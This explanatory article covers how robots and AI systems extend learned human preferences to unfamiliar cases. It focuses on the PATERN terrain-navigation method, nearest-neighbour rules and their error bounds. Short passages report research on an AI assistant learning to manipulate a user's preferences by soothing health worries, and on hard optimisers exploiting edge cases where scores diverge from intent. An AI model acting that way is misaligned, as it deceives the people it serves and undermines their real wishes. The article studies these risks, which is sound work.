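# Extending learned human preferences to unfamiliar observations

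## Stated preferences, sensor readings and unfamiliar situations

Extending a learned preference means inferring what a person would want in a new case from the preferences they have already expressed. The problem arises whenever someone teaches a machine with a limited set of examples and then uses it in situations those examples don't cover. Roboticists face it when a robot encounters objects or surfaces that were absent from its training data. Philosophers and AI safety researchers ask the more general question of how an artificial agent could learn human values that nobody has stated or demonstrated. One simple method is to find the known case most similar to the new one and assume that the person feels the same way about both.

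Suppose a delivery robot's owner has told it to prefer concrete to grass, and grass to loose rock. The robot has walked on all three, but now it reaches a pebble path, which the owner never mentioned. It can take the path or go around across the grass. The camera image matches none of the surfaces in its training data, but the pebbles feel much like concrete under its feet. *Wait, That Feels Familiar* (Karnan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a legged robot that handles this case by giving a new surface the preference attached to the known surface that feels most like it. The paper presents the inferred preference as a hypothesis. Nobody can know the operator's true preference without asking, and the method is for when the operator is unavailable.

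The operator is the person whose preferences the robot should follow. The situation is the state of the world the operator cares about, and the observation is the pixels, joint angles and accelerations that the robot's sensors record. Operators may care about more than the name of the surface. Karnan and colleagues mention wanting to protect flower beds and to spare the robot wear and tear. The operator's preferences concern situations, but the robot has only observations, and the two do not match one to one. Concrete in sunshine and concrete in shadow are the same situation to the operator but produce quite different images. Dry concrete and concrete that has not yet set might produce nearly the same image, though the operator would care very much which of them the robot walked on.

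### From a ranking to a rule for new cases

The operator has supplied a ranking of cases from most to least preferred. Planning software usually needs numbers, so engineers convert the ranking into a utility function *u*, which gives higher numbers to cases the operator prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) states that a person prefers *A* to *B* if and only if *u*(*A*) > *u*(*B*). Any numbers in the right order represent the ranking, so the utilities of concrete, grass and rock could be 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 2 and 1.

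The choice of numbers matters when the robot has to make trade-offs. Suppose the direct route crosses ten metres of grass, and a concrete path avoids the grass but adds forty metres. The ranking is not enough to choose between them, because it does not include how much the operator prefers concrete. *STERLING* (2023), a related project on robot navigation, has the operator rank groups of terrain images and fits a utility function to the answers, with the caveat that recovering absolute costs from a ranking is an under-constrained problem. So even on familiar terrain, the fitting procedure determines parts of the utility function that the operator's answers leave open.

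Nearest-neighbour generalisation extends the function to new cases with one rule: give a new case the preference attached to the most similar known case. In symbols,

$$\hat{u}(x') = u(x^*), \qquad x^* = \underset{x \in K}{\arg\min}\; d(x, x')$$

where *K* is the set of known cases, *x′* is the new case, *d* is a similarity measure (a rule that gives the distance between two cases, small when they are alike), and the hat on *u* marks a prediction. Suppose the pebble paving lies at distance 0.4 from concrete, 1.7 from grass and 2.1 from loose rock. Concrete is nearest, so the pebbles receive concrete's utility, and the robot takes the path.

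*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) follows the same pattern with a quite different method. Its robot arm learns a reward function (roughly, a utility function for a task) from human demonstrations. When the arm encounters an object that was not in the demonstrations, a language model picks the training object that plays the same part in the task, and the arm reuses the reward it learned for that object. If the task is packing art supplies and the demonstrations featured a paintbrush, the software scores a lump of moulding clay as though it were the paintbrush.

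In this form the rule can only assign values it already has. It gives pebble paving the same value as concrete, though the operator might well rank it slightly lower. Karnan and colleagues make a weaker claim in their own example, that an operator who prefers concrete to marble rocks will probably prefer pebble paving to marble rocks too. This claim is more plausible, and it is enough for many routes. But on a route that offers both pebbles and concrete, the rule would make the robot treat the two as interchangeable, which nothing the operator said supports.

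### Unfamiliar in different ways

Engineers call a case out-of-distribution when it is unlike the cases they trained the agent on. The term covers several problems that need different solutions.

The robot learned its surfaces in daylight, so concrete looks different in its images at night. The operator has already given an opinion of concrete, and that opinion has not changed, so the robot only has to recognize the concrete. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes while the probability of each label given the input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. One of the paper's examples is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. For the delivery robot, the label *y* would be the surface's place in the operator's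 ranking.

Pebble paving is a new surface that resembles a known one, concrete. The operator never stated a preference for it, so better recognition cannot recover one. The robot has to add a preference to the list, using the resemblance to concrete as evidence for which preference to add. Hodge and colleagues call this a semantic shift, which includes the appearance of classes missing from the training data.

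A new surface may also be unlike any known one, as when a robot that has only walked on concrete, grass and rock comes to a sheet of ice. The formula above still returns an answer, because some known surface is always nearest, however far away it is. Karnan and colleagues guard against this by counting a known surface as a match only if it lies within a fixed distance of the new one. If no known surface is that close, their method has nothing to copy, which they list among its limitations.

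Researchers who work on image classifiers also distinguish near from far out-of-distribution data, but they draw the line differently. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near cases as new classes without any other marked change in the images, and far cases as new classes that also differ in things like lighting or style. This kind of nearness depends on how images look. Pebble paving could look very different from concrete to a camera but feel similar underfoot, so whether a new thing resembles a known one depends on which sensor is used to compare them.

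The two literatures also classify concrete at night differently. *COOkeD* treats a known class under changed lighting as in-distribution, on the grounds that a classifier should cope with it, while Karnan and colleagues count lighting changes among the out-of-distribution conditions their robot faces. The wider definition suits the robot better, because a familiar pavement at night and a new surface both produce pixels it has not seen before, and it has to work out which one it is facing.

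All of this assumes that the operator's preferences don't change. Suppose the operator reseeds the lawn and wants the robot to keep off it for a month. The grass may look and feel the same, and the robot may recognise it perfectly, but the old ranking is now wrong. Hodge and colleagues call this concept shift, where *p*(*x*) stays the same but *p*(*y*|*x*) changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The assistant can identify fast food and has both of Alice's instructions, but it must decide whether her earlier or later preference has authority, and measuring the similarity between foods can't settle that.

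Carroll and colleagues add that an assistant can influence the preferences it serves. If its developers train it to maximise Alice's eventual satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Applying a known preference to a new case makes sense only if the person still holds that preference, and preferably if the agent did not cause it.

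An operator's complaint can be hard to classify for this reason. If the operator objects to the robot walking on pebbles, the robot has probably extrapolated badly. If the operator objects to it walking on concrete, either the operator has changed their mind or the original ranking left something out (for instance, that this concrete was still wet).

### The value generalization problem

The pebble problem is a case of what the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem, in which an AI must predict how someone values outcomes towards which that person has never shown any attitude. He describes it in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, a paper he presented at a workshop in 2023 and posted online in 2025. De Font-Reaulx uses himself as an example, saying that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show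 it, for instance by running away from one.

He models a person's values as a function *V* that assigns a number to every outcome the person cares about. The person can communicate the values of some of these outcomes, a subset *S*, through words and behaviour. The AI uses this evidence to build its own version of the function, *V′*. Even if *V′* agrees with *V* everywhere on *S*, that does not determine what *V′* assigns to outcomes outside *S*. In the robot's case, *S* contains concrete, grass and loose rock, and the robot has ranked all three correctly. It could still place pebble paving above concrete, between concrete and grass, between grass and rock, or below rock, and each of these four rankings fits everything the operator said.

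This problem differs from the more familiar one of underdetermination, in which a single piece of behaviour fits many different values. In De Font-Reaulx's example, a shopper called Ben picks a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. If the AI already knows that Ben hates anchovies, it has reason to think he picked up the wrong can. But even if the AI correctly interpreted everything Ben ever does or says, it would have solved the underdetermination problem only for *S*, and it would still have no values for the outcomes on which Ben never had a chance to act.

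Amin and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two failures of learned rewards. In the first, the robot misinterprets the evidence. Someone shows it how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, meaning that liquids should stay away from things that water damages, but the robot learns to avoid laptops. In the second, a reward function that is correct for every training case may assign arbitrary values to an object it has never processed, such as the moulding clay. In practice the two failures overlap, since the misreading about laptops may do no harm until the robot encounters a glass of water and a telephone. They still need different remedies, because more demonstrations with the same cup and laptop cannot establish a value for clay.

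Another question is whether *V* has a definite value at every point outside *S*. De Font-Reaulx assumes that it does by defining a person's valuation of an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it. On this definition, people can value things they have never thought about. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah is more doubtful, and says in *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) that people have not yet developed the criteria by which they would judge novel situations.

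The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry helps describe this disagreement by distinguishing three kinds of gap in someone's preferences. A gap may be resolvable in exactly one way, usually because the person has not reflected yet. It may be resolvable in several ways, with nothing to determine which. Or it may be irresolvable, as when someone cannot say whether they would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Predicting the operator's preference is a well-defined task only if the gap has a single resolution. Pebble paving presumably meets this condition, because an operator who is shown it will have a view. It is much less clear that people already have settled views about technologies nobody has invented.

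Could an agent fill the gaps with statistics? Sometimes it can. De Font-Reaulx points to Spotify, which predicts whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band by combining that listener's history with data from the wider population. But many values depend heavily on personal circumstances, for which he expects population data to be a poor guide, and an event that has never happened leaves no data at all. (His own proposal is to infer unknown values from the reasons behind known ones.)

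The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable, because an agent needs valuations for whatever it can bring about. A program that only chooses the next song needs its listener's preferences about songs. The delivery robot needs its operator's preferences about surfaces, but if it also had a budget and the authority to have paths repaved, it would need the operator's preferences about noise, cost, drainage and the neighbours' hedges too. Shah makes a related point by ranking value-learning systems by the range of inputs on which they behave sensibly, from one that learns which food a person likes to one that works out a person's life goals and helps achieve them.

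The room for error grows quickly with the number of new cases. If the operator has ranked three cases and the agent can reach *k* more, then, leaving ties aside, (3 + *k*)!/3! complete rankings agree with everything the operator said. That is 4 rankings for one new case, 6,720 for five, and more than a billion for ten. Most of them are implausible, and any sensible method will rule those out, but it has to rely on something other than the operator's stated ranking, since they all fit that equally well.

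In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong (2026) gives another reason to expect trouble from capable agents. An agent that optimises hard searches for the outcomes that score highest on its goal as written, rather than meeting new outcomes at random. Armstrong argues that these high-scoring outcomes tend to be unusual edge cases, where the score no longer matches what people wanted. The argument depends on how much searching the agent does. A robot choosing between two footpaths hardly searches, and a mistake about pebbles leads only to a scuffed path or a late parcel. In a companion essay, *Value generalisation 2*, Armstrong expects failures of value generalisation to make a weak AI useless and a powerful one disastrous. De Font-Reaulx has a similar worry that AI systems with greater abilities than humans would need accurate valuations even of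 far-fetched catastrophes, for which there are no precedents to learn from.

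## A robot that infers terrain preferences from how the ground feels

The pebble example comes from PATERN (Preference extrApolation for Terrain-awarE Robot Navigation), a method that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and their collaborators published online in September 2023. Karnan and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation in Yokohama in May 2024. Newer terrain systems exist, but Karnan and colleagues framed the problem in the way described above.

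PATERN uses how the ground feels because its appearance is unreliable. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (Karnan, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that includes the PATERN work, gives the example of fallen leaves, which can make a pavement, a lawn and a forest trail look alike to a camera even though they feel different to walk on. Concrete, on the other hand, feels the same in sunshine and shadow even though it looks different. Proprioception strictly means a robot's sensing of its own joints and movement, but here, as in the PATERN paper, it also includes inertial and touch sensing.

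### Two earlier systems

PATERN builds on two systems from the same university. The first, VRL-PAP, learns terrain preferences from recordings of a person driving the robot, without anyone having to name or label the surfaces. Sikand, Rabiee and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning for Preference-Aware Path Planning*, reasoned that if a driver takes a longer route than necessary, the ground along the shorter one is probably worse. For each drive, their software plots a shorter route between the same two points, picks a spot on it well away from where the robot went, and treats the image of that spot as ground the driver avoided. This can be wrong if the driver took the longer route for another reason, such as making room for a cyclist.

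On four campus routes, a wheeled robot running VRL-PAP needed no human intervention to stay on the desired path. A planner that sorted the ground into predefined terrain classes averaged two to four interventions, depending on the route. The researchers then tested VRL-PAP in a place with gravel, which they wanted the robot to avoid but had not included in the training data. The robot failed to avoid the gravel until they retrained VRL-PAP with three more demonstrations, totaling 47 seconds of driving.

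That is very little work, but somebody has to be there to do it. The second system, *STERLING*, also depends on people. It groups terrain without labels, using the correlation between how each place looks and how it feels, but when the robot reaches a surface that fits none of the groups, it has to wait for the operator to rank that one too. Karnan describes PATERN as a wrapper around STERLING, with PATERN supplying a provisional preference when the operator can't.

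### Learning which surfaces are alike

The robot needs a similarity measure to find the known surface most like a new one. PATERN learns two representation spaces for this, one for how terrain looks and one for how it feels. Each observation is a point in a space, and the distance between two points measures how different the observations are.

For the visual observations, the software redraws the camera image as if seen from above and cuts out patches of ground 64 pixels square. A robot can't see the ground it is standing on, so the patch for any given spot comes from images taken on the way there. For feel, the software takes the last two seconds of readings at that spot, including the body's rotation and vertical acceleration, the angles and speeds of the joints, and an estimate of how deep the feet sink. It reduces these readings to measures of average and spread, plus a power spectrum,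 which shows how strongly they oscillate at each frequency. The result therefore doesn't depend on where the robot was in its stride when the two seconds began.

A neural network called an encoder, with about 250,000 adjustable parameters, then converts each image patch into eight numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in the visual space. A second encoder, with about 4,000 parameters, does the same for the proprioceptive readings. The two spaces are separate, so a distance in one can't be used to infer a distance in the other.

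Karnan and colleagues train both encoders with a triplet loss, which compares three observations at a time: an anchor *a*, another observation *s* of the same terrain, and an observation *o* of some other terrain. The penalty is

$$\ell = \max\bigl(0,\; d(a,s) - d(a,o) + 1\bigr)$$

where *d* is the distance between two points in the space. Suppose the anchor is a patch of concrete, a second patch of concrete lies 0.3 away, and a patch of grass lies 0.9 away. The penalty is 0.3 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.4, and training adjusts the encoder to reduce it. It reaches zero once the grass is at least 1.0 farther from the anchor than the other concrete is. Repeated over many triplets, this gathers each terrain into a cluster and pushes the clusters apart.

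Forming these triplets to train the encoders requires terrain labels. To make labelling easy, the researchers recorded each training walk on a single surface, so one label covered the whole recording.

### From the ranking to a path

The operator then ranks the known terrains. Another small network, the visual utility function, maps each point in the visual space to a non-negative number. Training penalises it unless it scores the preferred terrain in each pair higher by some margin. A second utility function scores points in the proprioceptive space. It learns to match the visual function's output for the same spot, so the two functions come to agree on familiar ground.

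The robot's planner adds two costs for each candidate path, one for how far the path would leave it from the goal and one for the terrain. The terrain cost of a path Γ is

$$J_P(\Gamma) = \sum_{s \in \Gamma} e^{-u_{\text{vis}}(s)}$$

where *s* runs over the positions along the path and *u*<sub>vis</sub>(*s*) is the visual utility of the ground at that position. High utility therefore means low cost. If concrete, grass and rock have utilities 3, 2 and 1, each position costs about 0.05 on concrete, 0.14 on grass and 0.37 on rock.

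With this formula, the robot can resolve trade-offs that a ranking leaves open. In the earlier choice between ten metres of grass and a concrete route forty metres longer, counting one position per metre gives a cost of about 1.35 for the grass and 2.49 for the fifty metres of concrete, so on terrain cost alone the robot should cross the grass. Raising the utility of concrete from 3 to 4 leaves the operator's ranking unchanged but reduces the cost of the concrete route to 0.92, so the robot should go around. The formula also never rules a surface out completely. No position can cost more than 1, so a long enough detour over the best terrain always costs more than a short crossing of the worst.

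Karnan adds that the researchers adjusted the balance between the preference cost and the other navigation costs by hand during the trials, which takes expertise, and suggests that future systems could learn it from demonstrations. This balance affects how far the robot will detour to follow the operator's ranking, but the ranking contains no information about it.

Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* that most methods based on learned terrain spaces need retraining whenever an operator's preferences change.

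### When sight and feel disagree

So far the robot can only handle terrain it was trained on. To detect unfamiliar terrain, PATERN compares the predictions of its two utility functions, which are nearly equal on known ground. On a surface that looks new, the visual function is working outside its training data and its predictions may be unreliable, while the proprioceptive function may still be receiving inputs similar to those it was trained on. Karnan and colleagues use the mean squared difference between the two predictions as the sign of unfamiliar terrain.

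Suppose the robot steps onto pebbles. The visual function returns 1.2, close to its value for rock, but the proprioceptive function returns 2.8, close to its value for concrete. The squared difference is 2.56. On concrete, the two might return 3.0 and 2.9, a squared difference of 0.01. The larger difference on pebbles suggests that one of the predictions is wrong, and PATERN assumes it is the visual one. The researchers say that any other method of detecting novelty could replace this test.

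This test measures disagreement about how good a surface is, so it can miss an unfamiliar surface. If the robot has never seen red brick but happens to score it correctly from the camera image, the test won't flag the brick as new, though this does no harm to the route. It is worse when both functions agree and are wrong. For example, a neighbour's concrete forecourt may look and feel exactly like the public pavement, so comparing the two scores can't reveal that the neighbour has asked the operator to keep the robot off it.

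Comparing the visual and proprioceptive utilities could reveal that concrete has not yet set, but only after the robot has left footprints in it. The surface looks like dry concrete, so the visual utility is high. The touch readings register the feet sinking, so the proprioceptive utility may well be lower.

The test also catches some mistakes more easily than others, because it needs both kinds of reading from the same spot. If the visual function scores pebbles too high, the robot walks on them and collects the evidence needed to correct the score. If it scores them too low, the planner avoids them whenever it can, and the mistake may persist indefinitely. Some deliberate exploration would help, and Karnan proposes safe and curiosity-driven exploration for STERLING, which also has to learn by walking on terrain.

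### Copying the preference and retraining the camera model

After the robot has walked on unfamiliar terrain, PATERN extends the operator's preferences in four steps. It first collects images and proprioceptive readings from the same locations. The proprioceptive encoder then turns the readings into points, which PATERN clusters. Next, PATERN finds the nearest cluster of known terrain in the same space. If that cluster lies within a distance of 1.0, the new terrain inherits its place in the operator's ranking. Finally, PATERN adds the new images, labeled with the inherited preference, to the old training data and retrains the visual encoder and the visual utility function.

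The threshold of 1.0 equals the margin in the triplet loss. Karnan and colleagues say only that it works well in practice, but the loss gives some reason for the choice. If training has brought every penalty to zero, any two observations of different known terrains are at least 1.0 apart. A new surface within 1.0 of the concrete cluster is therefore closer to concrete than training would normally allow grass or rock to be. However, the encoder learned to distinguish only three surfaces. Pebbles were not in the triplets, so training did not push them away from concrete, even if an operator would want the two kept apart.

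Even after the robot finds a match by feel, its visual model needs retraining because the robot has to choose a path before it can feel the ground. The planner therefore uses only the visual utility function. Proprioception supplies a label for the pebbles underfoot, and retraining attaches that label to their appearance, so the planner can score pebbles from a distance the next time the robot approaches them.

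The same four steps also work in the dark. At night the camera model may fail to recognise concrete, but the robot can still recognise it by feel through its legs, so it assigns the preference for concrete to the night-time images.

### Trials on campus

The researchers tested PATERN on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot. They first steered it around the Austin campus to collect two hours of training data on concrete, grass and marble rocks. They made eight five-minute recordings on each surface, all in sunny daylight. The operator ranked concrete first, grass second and marble rocks last.

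They then chose three test environments. Environment 1 contained only known surfaces. Environment 2 included pebble pavement, and environment 3 had bushes as well as tree shadows that changed how the ground looked. They tested environments 2 and 3 both by day and at night. Each method made five attempts to reach the same goal in each environment.

The researchers compared PATERN with four other automated methods. One avoided obstacles and ignored the type of terrain. RCA estimated how comfortable each surface would be to travel over. GANav sorted the image into terrain classes learned from an existing dataset. The fully supervised method learned terrain costs directly from the operator's preferences. RCA and the fully supervised method were trained with eight extra daytime recordings of each new terrain that PATERN did not receive. For reference, a person also steered the robot along a preferred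 path in each environment.

Wherever the original PATERN model failed, the researchers used the experience gathered in that environment to produce an adapted model, and gave it five attempts too. Environment 1 needed no adaptation. This table shows the average percentage of the path that agreed with the operator's preferences:

| Method | Env. 1 | Env. 2, day | Env. 2, night | Env. 3, day | Env. 3, night |
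|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 44.0 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| RCA (ride comfort) | 100 | 97.3 | 67.4 | 100 | 99.4 |
| GANav (terrain classes) | 93.9 | 71.6 | 71.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Fully supervised (all terrains ranked) | 100 | 100 | 71.7 | 100 | 93.6 |
| PATERN before adaptation | 100 | 94.1 | 71.6 | 81.3 | 100 |
| PATERN after adaptation | – | 100 | 98.2 | 100 | 100 |

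The second table gives the mean Hausdorff distance from the human's path. This measures how far two paths stray from each other, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Env. 1 | Env. 2, day | Env. 2, night | Env. 3, day | Env. 3, night |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 2.87 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 3.44 | 3.69 |
| RCA (ride comfort) | 0.84 | 0.91 | 6.06 | 2.57 | 7.37 |
| GANav (terrain classes) | 1.47 | 2.98 | 3.07 | 0.90 | 1.42 |
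| Fully supervised (all terrains ranked) | 0.58 | 0.44 | 2.74 | 0.76 | 6.75 |
| PATERN before adaptation | 0.54 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 2.31 | 5.76 |
| PATERN after adaptation | – | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Alignment improved most at night in environment 2, where adaptation raised it from 71.6% to 98.2%, so the robot kept almost entirely to preferred ground. The planner that ignored terrain scored 68.8% there, which means that before adaptation, the robot's knowledge of the operator's preferences barely helped it in the dark.

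Alignment can mislead on its own. Karnan and colleagues warn that a robot that stops on a concrete path and never reaches its goal can still score 100%. Something like this probably happened at night in environment 3, where the unadapted model had perfect alignment but strayed 5.76 from the human's path. Adaptation cut that distance to 0.76. RCA scored 99.4% alignment in the same place, but its distance was 7.37.

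The daytime result in environment 2 is the most informative about extending preferences to new surfaces, because the pebbles were new but the lighting was ordinary. Adaptation raised alignment from 94.1% to 100% and reduced the distance from 2.31 to 0.56, as one would expect if the robot had learned to treat pebbles like concrete. Environment 3 is harder to interpret because it combined a new surface with shadows. In the night trials everything looked different, so much of the improvement may have come from recognising familiar terrain again.

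By day, the fully supervised method followed the human's path slightly more closely than adapted PATERN (0.44 against 0.56 in environment 2, and 0.76 against 0.86 in environment 3), but it needed the operator's preferences for the new terrains, which PATERN did not. At night, it did much worse than adapted PATERN. The night-time comparison was uneven because the supervised method was trained on daytime data, while each adapted PATERN model had learned from the environment where it was tested. A supervised method trained on night-time recordings might have done as well. PATERN still has a practical advantage, because the robot can label its own night-time images without asking anyone.

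Without any local training, GANav had perfect alignment and a distance of 0.90 in environment 3 by day, almost the same as adapted PATERN. It did badly in environment 2, so a ready-made classifier may be enough in some places but not others.

The evidence for the adapted models has a more serious limitation, because the researchers retrained a separate model for each environment and tested it in that same environment. This suits a delivery robot that walks the same streets every day. But the results do not show whether a robot that learned about pebbles in one courtyard would score them correctly in another, or whether one model could be updated many times without losing what it learned earlier. The tables also give averages over five trials but not how much the trials varied.

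Finally, both tables score whole routes, which is a fairly blunt test of the copied preferences. In environment 3, the robot would have preferred concrete to bushes whether it had given bushes the rank of grass or that of marble rocks. Where a concrete route was available, both inferences would tend to produce the same path. To distinguish the two inferences, the researchers would have needed a route that forced a choice between bushes and one of the less preferred surfaces.

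### The three-mile trail

Karnan and colleagues also took the robot on a three-mile section of the Ann and Roy Butler trail in Austin, where it had to prefer dirt, gravel and concrete to bushes, mulch and rocks. A river runs beside the trail, so a bad choice of terrain could have put the robot in the water.

The researchers added about five minutes of data on dirt, bushes and mulch to the campus model, then used PATERN to extrapolate preferences and adapt the model. The robot completed the trail in about an hour, and the operator had to intervene unexpectedly once because of the terrain. The operator could also take control at forks in the path or to let pedestrians and cyclists pass.

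The hike is good evidence that the method can run for an hour outside a short test course with little new data. It is weaker evidence that preference extrapolation was responsible. The researchers describe the hike as a qualitative experiment and report no run of the unadapted model on the same trail, so we don't know how many interventions that model would have needed.

### Surfaces that feel alike but matter differently

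PATERN assumes that operators' terrain preferences depend partly on how the ground feels, through properties such as bumpiness, stability and traction. The campus trials were a fairly easy test of that assumption. RCA, which estimated ride comfort and had no access to the operator's ranking, scored 100% alignment in environment 1 and 97.3% and 100% in the other two by day, so choosing the smoothest ground there would nearly always have kept a robot on the operator's preferred terrain. The trials could therefore show that feel was a useful guide in those places, but they were unlikely to reveal cases where it isn't.

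Such cases are easy to construct. In one of the STERLING trials that Karnan reports, an operator rated grass and pavement as equally good, and RCA failed all five attempts because it followed inertial readings instead of the operator's preference. An operator can also care about something the robot's feet don't detect. Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2024) rank concrete above grass in *PACER*, a later system from the same university, to avoid trampling lawns, though they regard both as relatively safe for the robot. A flower bed might feel much like any other soft ground. PATERN's trials were not designed to include two surfaces that feel alike but matter differently to the operator, and with three known terrains and a handful of new ones, they were unlikely to include such a pair by accident.

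Karnan and colleagues mention other limits. The robot must already have walked on something that feels similar, or it has no preference to copy. It needs inertial, joint or touch sensors as well as a camera. The method for cutting image patches out of the camera view treats the ground as flat, so stairs and boulders are a problem. The researchers suggest adding depth sensors to handle uneven terrain.

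They also acknowledge that the robot has to physically cross a surface before it can extend a preference to it, which may be unsafe or impossible. This matters little for pebble paving, where a wrong guess means one walk along a path the operator might have disliked. But with a frozen pond, the robot would have to stand on the ice to get the readings it needs to avoid it.

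## What nearest-neighbour generalisation assumes

PATERN copies preferences between surfaces that feel alike, assuming that the operator values them about equally. Every nearest-neighbour method relies on a similar assumption, from which statisticians can calculate how wrong a copied value may be, how many known cases the method needs, and how much worse it performs when those cases are in the wrong places.

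### One neighbour or several

The one-neighbour rule copies the utility of the nearest known case, as in the earlier formula $\hat{u}(x') = u(x^*)$. The *k*-neighbour rule averages the utilities of the *k* nearest known cases:

$$\hat{u}_k(x') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} u(x_{(i)})$$

Here *x*<sub>(1)</sub> is the known case nearest to the new case *x′*, *x*<sub>(2)</sub> is the next nearest, and so on. In *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) apply the same average to yes-or-no labels, coded 1 and 0, and predict yes when the average is at least one half.

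In the pebble example, concrete, grass and loose rock lay at distances 0.4, 1.7 and 2.1 from the pebbles and had utilities 3, 2 and 1. Using one neighbour gives the pebbles a utility of 3, using two gives 2.5, and using three gives 2. With only three known cases, the three-neighbour rule gives every new surface a utility of 2, whatever it feels like.

Averaging is more useful when there are many known cases with unreliable labels. If an operator scored hundreds of patches of ground and made occasional mistakes, averaging would dilute them. But a larger *k* also brings in more distant cases, which are less relevant. *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov and Hang, 2024) therefore varies *k*, using many neighbours where known cases are plentiful and few where they are scarce. PATERN has a handful of ranked terrains and no repeated labels to average, so it uses one neighbour.

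### How wrong a copied preference can be

Nobody can limit the error without limiting how quickly utility changes from one case to another. The Lipschitz condition does this by requiring, for some fixed number *L* and every pair of cases,

$$|u(x) - u(x')| \le L \cdot d(x, x')$$

If *L* = 1, two cases at distance 0.4 can differ in utility by at most 0.4. The error bound follows in one step, because the rule's prediction for *x′* is the true utility of *x*\*:

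$$|\hat{u}(x') - u(x')| = |u(x^*) - u(x')| \le L \cdot d(x^*, x')$$

So the inherited utility is wrong by at most *L* times the distance to the neighbour. Kpotufe and Martinet use a more general inequality that covers several neighbours and noisy labels. It reduces to this one when *k* = 1 and the labels have no noise.

Suppose *L* = 1 and the operator has given one known case a utility of 3 and another a utility of 1. A new case A is near the one with utility 3, and a new case B is near the one with utility 1. The table shows what the bound allows at two sets of distances.

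| New case | Distance to neighbour | Copied utility | Possible true utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, close | 0.4 | 3 | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| B, close | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| A, farther off | 1.2 | 3 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| B, farther off | 1.2 | 1 | −0.2 to 2.2 |

At the close distances the ranges don't overlap, so the operator must prefer A. At distance 1.2 both cases could have any utility from 1.8 to 2.2, and B might be better. In general, the bound determines the order when *L* times the sum of the two distances is smaller than the gap between the copied utilities. The copied utilities are 3 and 1 in both pairs, a gap of 2, but the distances add up to 1.1 in the close pair and 2.4 in the other. An agent that keeps only the copied utilities therefore can't tell which comparisons are reliable.

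The other known cases also limit the answer. With *L* = 1, the pebbles' utility must be between 2.6 and 3.4 based on their distance from concrete, between 0.3 and 3.7 based on their distance from grass, and between −1.1 and 3.1 based on their distance from loose rock. Only values from 2.6 to 3.1 meet all three limits, and any of these is consistent with the Lipschitz condition and with everything the operator said. The operator must therefore prefer pebbles to grass, but might like them slightly more or slightly less than concrete. This is enough to support Karnan and colleagues' weaker claim that pebbles rank above marble rocks.

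Even if the assumption behind copying holds, the midpoint of the range, 2.85, is a safer estimate than the copied value of 3, because it could be wrong by at most 0.25 rather than 0.4.

All of this depends on *L*, which nobody tells the agent. The known cases give a minimum. If concrete and loose rock are 2.3 apart and differ in utility by 2, then *L* is at least 0.87. The known cases can't give a maximum, because utility might change sharply somewhere between them.

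*L* also depends on the numbers used to represent the operator's ranking. Multiplying every utility by ten multiplies *L* by ten and leaves every conclusion about order unchanged, but stretching only part of the scale can weaken the bound. Raising concrete's utility from 3 to 100 preserves the operator's ranking but requires *L* to be at least 43. A new surface near grass and another near rock would then need distances that add up to less than about 0.02 for the bound to determine their order.

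Sometimes no value of *L* satisfies the condition. The neighbour's concrete forecourt looks and feels exactly like the public pavement, so the distance between them is zero, and the condition requires them to have equal utility. But the operator has promised to keep the robot off the forecourt, and so prefers the pavement. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on both the similarity measure and the operator's preferences.

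### Values the rule can never return

The one-neighbour rule gives a new case the utility of a known case, and averaging several neighbours gives it a utility between their lowest and highest. A new case can therefore never score below the worst known case or above the best one.

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a pond, and the nearest known surface to the pond is loose rock, at a distance of 5. With *L* = 1, the pond's utility could be anything from −4 to 6. The rule returns 1, the utility of rock. In PATERN's path-cost formula, with one position per metre, ten metres at that utility cost 3.7, the same as about 74 metres of concrete. If the dry route were longer than that, terrain cost alone would make the robot choose the water. PATERN's distance limit of 1.0 prevents this mistake because even the nearest known surface is too far away for the robot to copy its utility.

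The upper limit has some value as a safeguard. Armstrong worried that capable agents, by optimising hard, would find strange cases with very high scores. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, no strange case can outscore the best familiar one, so an agent gains nothing by searching far from what it knows, although it might still treat a strange case as equally good. The lower limit offers no comparable protection, because an agent whose operator has only mentioned scuffed paths and late parcels will score every disaster as no worse than a late parcel.

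Like PATERN, the method in Viel (2026), *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, sets a distance limit, because distant observations generally carry no relevant information about a smooth function. When the neighbours lie beyond that limit, Viel's method returns zero. This is harmless in a statistical average, but for a robot the meaning of zero depends on the utility scale. If the known surfaces have utilities 3, 2 and 1, zero ranks an unfamiliar surface below all of them, including loose rock. Utilities of −1, −2 and −3 would rank the known surfaces in the same order, but zero would then place every unfamiliar surface above them.

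### The cost of many dimensions

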